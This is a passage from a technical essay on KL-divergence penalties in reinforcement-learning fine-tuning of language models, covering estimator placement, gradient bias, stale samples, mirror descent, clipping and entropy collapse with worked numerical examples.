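But even a small β strongly favours fluent text, because log probabilities add up over a reply. If a page of nonsense is 400 nats less likely than a sensible reply under the reference policy, it needs a reward 8 points higher to become equally likely at β = 0.02. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated the model's outputs highest when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and values of 0 and 2 gave poor results.

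### Two ways to estimate the penalty

The two most common ways to estimate the KL divergence from samples, K1 and K3, come from a blog post by John Schulman. With π0 now standing for the reference policy, whatever model that is, they are

K1(y) = ln( π(y)/π0(y) )

K3(y) = π0(y)/π(y) − 1 + ln( π(y)/π0(y) )

K1 is the log ratio from the definition of the reverse KL. K3 adds π0/π − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's outputs, so both estimators have the right average. Here are their values for the policy from the first section that had developed a strong taste for "red":

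| Output | Reference policy | Policy | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| blue | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | 20.78 |
| yellow | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | 20.78 |
| Average over the policy's outputs | | | 0.60 | 0.60 |

K3 is never negative, and it is usually less noisy than K1 when the two models are close. In this example the models are far apart, and K3 is much noisier than K1 because two rare outputs account for most of its average.

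The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser differentiates. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted K1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. *DeepSeekMath* used K3 and put it in the loss instead of the reward to keep the calculation of GRPO's advantages simple.

### Why a correct estimate can give the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that putting either estimator in the loss generally produces the wrong gradient. Let k(y) be an estimator whose average over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence. The policy appears twice in that average, once in the probabilities and once inside k, so the product rule gives two terms:

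∇KL = E[ ∇k(y) ] + E[ k(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Code that differentiates a loss computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled outputs as fixed. Subtracting k from the reward and using a policy gradient computes only the second term.

For K1, the reference policy doesn't change during training, so ∇k(y) is just ∇ log π(y). Its average is

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

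because probabilities always add up to one. K1 in the loss therefore applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of β, and only adds noise. The second term must then be the whole gradient, which is why K1 works correctly in the reward.

For K3, the extra part π0/π has the gradient −(π0/π) · ∇ log π. Averaging this over the policy's outputs gives

−Σ π0(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇KL(π0 ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL, so with K3 in the loss, the code reports an estimate of the reverse KL but penalises the forward KL. If each output is a single choice, as in the colour example, the optimum is the one given earlier for a forward KL penalty.

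Putting K3 in the reward leaves out the first term, so the expected gradient is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient. This can push the policy away from the reference. In the colour example, K3 is 20.78 for "blue" and 0.18 for "red", so subtracting it from the reward penalises "blue" far more, even though the policy now rarely gives that answer.

The next table shows this for a policy with an adjustable score for each colour. The third column is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the score for "red". A positive number means the penalty makes "red" less likely, as it should.

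| Placement | Expected gradient | Derivative for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | 0.08 |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.40 |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | 0.48 |

Using K3 in the loss pulls this policy toward the reference six times as strongly as the correct gradient does. The two pulls are about equal when the policy is close to the reference.

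Language models complicate this because the code applies the estimators token by token. With K3 in the loss, the penalty is the forward KL between the two models' next-token distributions, given text generated by the policy. Tang and Munos point out that this doesn't match any standard divergence between complete outputs. The penalty also ignores how a token affects later penalties. In the exotic fruit example, the later penalty under the optimal policy is 0.40 after "dragon" and 0.02 after "passion", but a token-level loss doesn't include that difference when it adjusts the probability of "dragon".

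K3 in the loss can be seen as a mistake or a choice. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the direction of the KL as one of several design options and derive the right loss for each. Tang and Munos call the usual implementation a bug because the code was meant to penalise the reverse KL.

Several methods give the correct gradient. One is to add the same estimator to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule. Another is to put half the squared log ratio, known as K2, in the loss. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is log(π/π0) · ∇ log π, whose average is the correct gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead sums the KL exactly over the k most likely next tokens and uses the sampled token to estimate the rest.

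### Does the estimator affect results?

Shah and colleagues tested all four placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Each starting model was its own reference policy, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. To isolate the effect of the penalty, they used RLOO, a simple variant of REINFORCE, and updated each policy only on its own fresh samples.

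K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, including three of the four Llama runs. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty. Both results fit the derivation. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable placements on other tests. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, and the table shows its average relative improvement. The Qwen figures are for β = 0.05.

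| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

In a further test on Qwen at β = 0.1, K3 in the loss alone did worse than all three placements with correct gradients: K1 in the reward, K1 in both the reward and the loss, and K3 in both.

The correct gradient may not fully explain the improvement. The comparison holds β fixed, but K3 in the loss can act as a much stronger penalty at the same β, as it does in the colour example. In these experiments, a larger β generally lowered performance with either placement, and on a separate code reasoning task, training with no penalty did best. K3 in the loss might therefore do worse partly because its penalty is stronger. A fairer test would tune β separately for each placement. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept the forward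 KL lower while K1 in the reward led to lower entropy, but they say that this doesn't explain the difference in performance.

Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL, which avoids much of this problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems at β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards for a given KL. They suggest this is because the model stayed so close to its reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal.

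The choice of gradient made a large difference when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL, with no other reward. Putting K3 in the loss reduced that divergence very little, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

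They also ran a simulation with 100 possible outputs, few enough to compute the tilted distribution exactly. With the correct gradient, the policy ended closer to the tilted distribution as the number of samples per update grew. With K3 in the loss, the policy settled at a different distribution, and more samples didn't bring it closer to the tilted one.

Two reports describe instability with K3 in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage. When the estimators were applied to whole outputs, training collapsed with K1, was unstable with K3 and stayed stable with K2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference policy. K3's gradient weights each sampled token by π0/π, which is 25 for "blue"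 in the colour example and would be 2,500 if the policy gave "blue" a probability of 0.0001.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* fixes this by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. When the samples come from the current policy, this ratio equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero, so differentiating through it restores the missing term in the product rule, at least for each token taken separately.

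### Samples from an older policy

Another purpose of that ratio is to correct for stale samples. The gradient formulas above average over the current policy's outputs, but generating text is slow, so training code often reuses samples after the policy has changed. In the training of *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the model generated 8,192 answers at a time, and the developers split them into 16 batches. By the last batch, the policy had changed 15 times since generating the answers.

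The problem is worse for agents. Zhang (2026) explains in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that agents' episodes can last minutes and end at unpredictable times, so some samples come from much older versions of the policy. The generation and training software can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even when both use the same weights.

The exact correction weights each output by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. This weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1.6 after 1,000 tokens and 5 after 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, a weight one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is about 150 times the median, so a few outputs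 dominate the update.

GRPO avoids this by using the ratio for one token at a time. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction would need the product of all the ratios up to that token. GRPO's original KL term has no such ratio. Zhang, Liu and colleagues identified this omission before *DeepSeek-V3.2* adopted its correction. Their method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on AIME problems, but it also changed the clipping and the reference policy, so the gain doesn't show how much the missing ratio matters.

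### When is the optimum still a fixed point?

A biased update might still be acceptable if it leaves the optimal policy alone once training gets there. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates have this property. They consider updates that average

w(y) · [ R(y) − b ] · ∇ log π(y)

over samples from an older policy. Here w is a weight, b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt, and R is the reward, with or without the KL penalty. They prove that there are only two general ways to keep the optimum as a fixed point. One is to use the exact weights, with all their noise. The other is to include the KL penalty in R and set the baseline to β · ln Z, the soft value of the prompt.

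The second way works because of the equation behind the original proof. At the optimum,

r(y) − β · ln( p(y)/π0(y) ) = β · ln Z

for every output. The penalised reward is therefore the same for all outputs, including bad ones. For the bakery names at β = 1, it is 0.55 for each of the four. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 leaves zero, so the policy stays where it is no matter which names the older policy happened to sample.

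This doesn't require computing Z. At the optimum, every answer to a given prompt has the same penalised reward, so the average over a group of answers is the right baseline. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting update reduces the within-group variance of the penalised rewards, which is zero at the tilted distribution.

The trick fails without a KL penalty because correct and incorrect answers still have different rewards at the optimum, so no single baseline can cancel all the rewards. If the samples came from an older policy, the unweighted update would generally keep changing a policy that was already optimal.

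If the baseline is too low by δ, the update gains an extra term, δ · ∇ log π(y), averaged over the old samples. This term is supervised training on the older policy's outputs, so it pulls the current policy back toward the older one. Cao and colleagues show that a small pull can help when the old samples cover only part of what the policy might write, because it makes the policy rely less on outputs that the data barely covers.

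The result doesn't cover GRPO as published. GRPO computes its advantages from the plain rewards and applies the penalty separately in the loss, so the advantages don't vanish at the optimum. The result also requires that adding a given token to a given text always has the same outcome. The hotel agent can get different rewards for the same action, depending on whether its bid succeeds, so the penalised reward can't be constant. Finally, training can stay at a fixed point once it gets there, but reaching it requires samples that cover the outputs the policy might learn to write.

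Zhang's method also uses old samples without weights. It penalises KL divergence from the policy that produced them, which makes that policy the prior for the update. This also changes the target, because each round's posterior can become the next round's prior, and the same reward is then counted again as if it were new evidence.

Shah and colleagues tested stale samples by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable when they used no penalty, put K1 in the loss, or put K3 in the reward. At β = 0.005, training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, although neither gives an unbiased gradient with stale samples.

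### Which gaps matter most?

The evidence is strongest for the prior and β. Adding pretraining data raised the largest InstructGPT model's SQuADv2 score by 18 points, and removing the KL penalty or making it a hundred times stronger lowered human ratings. These experiments are from 2022, but each changed only one ingredient, and the effects were large.

Putting K3 in the reward caused collapse in both model families, for the reason shown in the derivation. Putting K1 in the loss fails less dramatically, but it applies no penalty on average, whatever value of β the developer sets.

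The practical effect of choosing K1 in the reward over K3 in the loss is less clear. K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, so it is a sensible default, especially when the policy moves far from its reference. But differences in effective penalty strength could explain some of the gains that Shah and colleagues measured.

The evidence on stale samples is the least direct. The Countdown runs show that stale samples can destabilise training, but those tests measured accuracy, not how far the final policy is from the tilted distribution. Long agent episodes make stale samples a bigger problem, and Cao and colleagues' solution assumes predictable outcomes, which these episodes don't have.

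## What remains of the picture when reasoning models are trained without the penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty from their training objective, which sets β to zero. The objective then no longer depends on the base model, and every policy that is always correct is optimal. But training still starts from the base model and moves away from it in small steps. If the steps take a particular form, they pass through the same tilted distributions that would be optimal with a penalty.

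### Who dropped the penalty, and who kept it

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the penalty-free variant of GRPO used in several of the experiments above, argues that reasoning models don't need the penalty. RLHF aims to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to write long chains of thought moves far away anyway. The system reached 50% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while DeepSeek's run on the same model reached 47% in twice as many steps. That score is weak evidence about the penalty, because the paper attributes the rise from 30% with plain GRPO to five other changes. The largest gain, eight points, came from skipping problems on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

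Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a different reason for dropping the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this weakness. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and compute that the reference policy would use.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, says that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially" even with a KL penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference policy to calculate the penalty isn't worth the compute. After early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian, the developers added a small reward for staying in the user's language. *Olmo 3* (December 2025), which documents a family of open models, calls removing the KL term common practice and reports that doing so caused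 neither over-optimisation nor instability.

*DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, also trains without the penalty. It includes a KL term in the GRPO objective but sets its coefficient to 0.0. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a reverse KL to combine several experts into one model. Its developers train separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding with GRPO, then train a single model to imitate them by minimising the reverse KL from that model to the experts. With only one expert, this second stage is equivalent to KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the reward β · ln(expert/π0), because the tilted distribution for that reward is the expert itself.

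Some developers kept the penalty. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a β of 0.0001 in a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The paper suggests that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. *APO* (2025) trained models that read images as well as text. Models trained without the penalty did better on a mathematical reasoning test at most points in training, but consistently worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. By contrast, *Magistral* reports that penalty-free training on text alone maintained or improved image understanding and instruction following. The two projects used different models and data, so comparing them doesn't show when forgetting will occur.

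Policies trained without the penalty do diverge from the base model, but that doesn't show that the divergence is useful. If the base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the filtered model is only 4.61 nats away from it. In principle, a policy that is hundreds of nats away has changed much more than correctness required. But a real network often can't match the filtered model. It may need to write much longer reasoning to find the answer, and that alone can take it far from the base model.

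### How small steps preserve the prior

Suppose that each training step finds the policy that maximises

E[r] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ)

where πₜ is the current policy and η is now a step size. This is the familiar problem with πₜ in place of the base model and 1/η in place of β, so we already know its solution:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Zₜ

Optimisation theorists call this procedure mirror descent. Each step multiplies an output's probability by another factor of exp(η · r(y)) and rescales. The exponents add up, so after K steps from the base model the policy is

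π_K(y) = π0(y) · exp(Kη · r(y)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(Kη). For the bakery names with η = 1, one step gives the target at β = 1 and four steps give the target at β = 0.25:

| Output | Reward | Base model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Daily Bread | 1 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
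| Flour Power | 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Rye Smile | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Only the first of these steps uses the base model directly, but the base model's probabilities remain in the formula after every step. They count for less as the number of steps grows, so stopping early acts as a prior, and training for twice as long halves β.

With a verifier, each step multiplies the odds of success by exp(η). At η = 0.1, a problem with a base success rate of 1% reaches 50% after 46 steps and 99% after 92. Correct answers keep their relative probabilities throughout, so these updates lead to the filtered model even though the objective doesn't favour it.

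One can also assign a β to a run that had no penalty. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90%, the tilted distribution with a 90% success rate has a β of 0.23. The run may not have produced that distribution, because many other policies are also right 90% of the time.

The starting point also matters because training can only reinforce what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the base models they tested, including the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote remarks such as "wait" and rechecked their work before any reinforcement learning.

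Some training methods take steps of roughly this form. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses one based on the training of Kimi K2, in which each round pulls the new policy toward the current one. The method uses the average reward as its baseline, where an exact step would use the soft value. The paper shows that this introduces a bias, which the method can control by taking smaller steps, though it then needs more rounds. Smaller steps help because they bring the soft value closer to the average reward. At a success rate of 40%, the average reward is 0.40, while the soft value is 0.41 for a step with η = 0.1 and 0.91 for a step with η = 10.

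### What resetting the reference policy does

Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one is mirror descent with very long steps. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) describes an idealised version, in which each round uses the same penalty β₀ and the previous round's optimum as its reference. By the argument above, m such rounds give the tilted distribution with β = β₀/m. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 26 reference policies and a KL coefficient of 0.001. If each round had reached its optimum, the final β would have been about 0.00004.

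*Scaling Up RL* made resetting the reference policy a central part of its method. Toward the end of the first stage of training, validation performance became unstable and fell. The developers reset the reference policy and resumed with the same settings, and scores began to improve again. They reset it again in later stages when progress stalled. Over the whole run, average accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The second stage gives the clearest evidence that resets help, because later resets coincided with changes such as new training data or more samples per problem. But even in the second stage, the developers also cleared the optimiser's internal state, which could have helped by itself.

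A lower β in the theorem probably doesn't explain the improvement. With a verifier and a β of 0.0001, the target is already practically the filtered model, so halving β would make no visible difference. The developers' explanation is that the KL term had grown until it dominated the loss and slowed learning. It could grow that large despite the small β because they put the K3 estimator in the loss. If the policy has made a sampled token 100,000 times less likely, K3's probability ratio alone adds 10 to the penalty, even after multiplication by β.

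Resets also have a drawback. If the policy has lost some correct solutions by the time of a reset, the new reference policy has lost them too, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to this narrower distribution.

### Trust regions and clipping

A KL penalty toward the previous policy creates a trust region, a neighbourhood in which the latest samples are still a reliable guide to the effect of an update. It limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes. A penalty toward the base model is instead a prior, which keeps acting however slowly the policy moves. With both penalties, the policy converges to the tilted distribution for the chosen β, whereas with only the trust region it continues toward the highest reward.

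PPO and GRPO imitate a trust region by clipping. They take the ratio of each sampled token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated it. Once the ratio for a token in a good answer rises above 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2, raising it further no longer increases the objective. The limit applies anew to each batch, so a token's probability could still go from 1% to 90% in 25 batches.

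Clipping imitates the KL penalty only roughly, because it holds back rare tokens more than common ones. *DAPO* points out that an ε of 0.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012, but doesn't restrict a token with a probability of 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore discourages doubling a probability of 0.01, which produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats, but permits raising 0.9 to 0.99, which produces a divergence of 0.071 nats, about eighteen times as large.

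*DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8, a change it calls Clip-Higher. *Magistral* adopts the same idea and adjusts its upper limit between 1.26 and 1.28 during training.

### Why policy gradients leave the path

Even without clipping, ordinary policy gradient steps differ from mirror descent. Suppose each output has its own adjustable score and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, an arrangement known as a softmax. The gradient of the average reward with respect to an output's score is

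π(y) · a(y), where a(y) = r(y) − E[r]

Here a(y) is the output's advantage. Mirror descent would raise the score by η · r(y), with no factor of π(y). That factor appears because a policy samples common outputs more often and so reinforces them more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the consequence for any two outcomes. As training proceeds, the logarithm of π(y₁)/π(y₂) changes at the rate

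π(y₁) · a(y₁) − π(y₂) · a(y₂)

If two answers are equally good, the more common one pulls ahead. Under mirror descent, their ratio would stay the same.

With the verifier that accepts every bakery name except "The Bakery", the base model is right 40% of the time, so the advantage is 0.6 for each correct name and −0.4 for "The Bakery". The gradient is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for "Daily Bread" and 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.054 for "Flour Power". With a step size of 5, their scores rise by 0.90 and 0.27. Converting the scores back to probabilities and repeating the calculation gives the second step.

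| Output | Base model | Policy gradient, 1 step | Policy gradient, 2 steps | Mirror descent at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Bakery | 0.600 | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Daily Bread | 0.300 | 0.705 | 0.856 | 0.708 |
| Flour Power | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.212 |
| Rye Smile | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

After two steps, the policy is right 94% of the time, and "Daily Bread" has gone from 3.3 times as likely as "Flour Power" to 10.4 times. "Flour Power" and "Rye Smile" are now less likely than they were in the base model, even though the verifier always accepts them. This calculation uses exact gradients, so none of these changes are due to chance. With real samples, a group of eight answers would have a 92% chance of not containing "Rye Smile".

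Training can also reinforce a common output more strongly than a better one, at least at first. With the original bakery rewards, the gradient is 0.177 for "Daily Bread" and 0.016 for "Rye Smile", although "Rye Smile" has twice the reward.

With a verifier's rewards, the ratios between outcomes don't grow as fast as the exponential rate given in the paper. All correct answers have the same advantage, which shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, so the ratio grows more and more slowly. If we continue the example in very small steps until the policy is right 99.9% of the time, "Daily Bread" is about 70 times as likely as "Flour Power". The ratio has no upper limit, but each further increase requires many more steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation moves the policy along the same path faster.

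A language model doesn't have a separate score for each output, so reinforcing one proof may also make similar proofs more likely. This could weaken the effect or spread it to whole styles of solution. The formula therefore describes a pressure that ordinary policy gradients create, but it can't predict how much variety a particular model will lose.

### Taking the steps explicitly

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) tests a method that follows the mirror descent formula more closely. The method, TPO, samples a group of answers and standardises their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. It then multiplies each answer's current probability by the exponential of its standardised reward, normalises the results within the group, and trains the policy to match these target probabilities. Once the policy matches them, the gradient is zero. GRPO's gradient doesn't vanish in the same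 way, and in Kaddour's experiments it remained large even after accuracy stopped improving.

The main test used small transformers that learned from scratch to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and were rewarded only when the entire output was right. The table shows the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training.

| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
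| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO with β = 0 | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

Removing GRPO's penalty severely hurt performance here, but this is not evidence for keeping a penalty toward the base model, because the experiment had no base model. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the samples, so it acted as a trust region. The trust region mattered because the training code reused each batch for several updates, during which the policy could drift away from its samples. TPO also needed the current policy's probabilities. When Kaddour left them out of the target, the error at ten tokens rose above 99%.

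TPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy on GSM8K, about 85% to 87%, with language models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. On a graph-colouring task, the larger model scored close to zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO. The smaller model learned the task with either method, scoring 0.81 with GRPO and 0.96 with TPO.

With both methods, β varies from problem to problem. In an example with one correct answer, GRPO's update has a weight of √(μ/(1 − μ)), where μ is the current success rate. The weight is 0.33 at a success rate of 10% and 0.03 at 0.1%, so the model improves slowly on hard problems. TPO gives these problems more weight because standardising gives a rare success a higher score. If one of eight equally likely answers is correct, the target multiplies the odds of success within the group by about 21, but if four are correct, it multiplies them by only 7.4. After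 many steps, β would therefore differ considerably between problems.

### Falling entropy

Training without the penalty often leads to entropy collapse, where the policy's next-token probabilities become concentrated on a few tokens early in the run. In *DAPO*'s first experiments with PPO and GRPO, the answers within some groups became almost identical, which leaves GRPO with little training signal.

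Under a softmax, a small update changes the entropy by approximately

−Cov( ln π(y), Δz(y) )

where Δz(y) is the change in an output's score and the covariance is over the policy's outputs. Entropy falls if the update raises likely outputs more than unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues derived a relation of this kind for policy gradients in 2025. As *ENVS* (2026) recounts, they found that the relevant covariance stayed positive throughout training with PPO, GRPO and two other methods, so entropy kept falling.

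They also fitted a simple law to the relation between accuracy R and entropy H, which *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes as a negative exponential:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each run. Under this law, training gains accuracy by using up entropy, and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when H reaches zero. If entropy starts at 1 nat, the first half of its decline to zero produces 62% of the total gain. But this is a fitted curve, so it doesn't show that a different algorithm must have the same ceiling.

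Conditioning can lower entropy too, so lower entropy alone doesn't show that a policy has departed from the Bayesian picture. In the bakery-name example, conditioning on correctness removes the base model's most common answer and lowers the entropy from 0.93 nats to 0.64. Comparing policies with the same accuracy is a better test. After two policy gradient steps, the policy in the earlier table has an entropy of 0.53 nats, while the tilted distribution with the same success rate has 0.82. The additional 0.29 nats that the policy lost didn't make it more accurate.

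Several remedies slow the decline in entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) measured the effect of individual token updates under GRPO and found that those that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it. Clip-Higher partly counteracts this because many of the updates it stops clipping raise entropy. It has no effect if training makes only one update per batch, because the new and old probabilities are then equal when the gradient is computed, so nothing is clipped. *Scaling Up RL* found that sampling at a high temperature only delayed the collapse. It also used Clip-Higher, but found that a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable solution.

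### Does the filtered model describe the result?

If penalty-free training ended at the filtered model, the trained model would match or beat its base model at every k on the problems it trained on. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested several model families and algorithms on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models had a higher pass@1, but base models overtook them when k was large. The paper also found that the trained models' reasoning was already within the range of what the base models write, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve. This second finding fits the filtered model, which can't produce anything that the base model couldn't. The crossover doesn't fit, though the theorem covers only training problems and the benchmark problems lie outside training. Other work disputes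 how general the pattern is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base, and *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account that allows both shrinkage and expansion. In the Lean experiment, GRPO fell below its base model only without a penalty. An expansion in measured pass@k wouldn't refute the filtered model, because a base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly fail in 256 tries, whereas the filtered model would succeed on the first.
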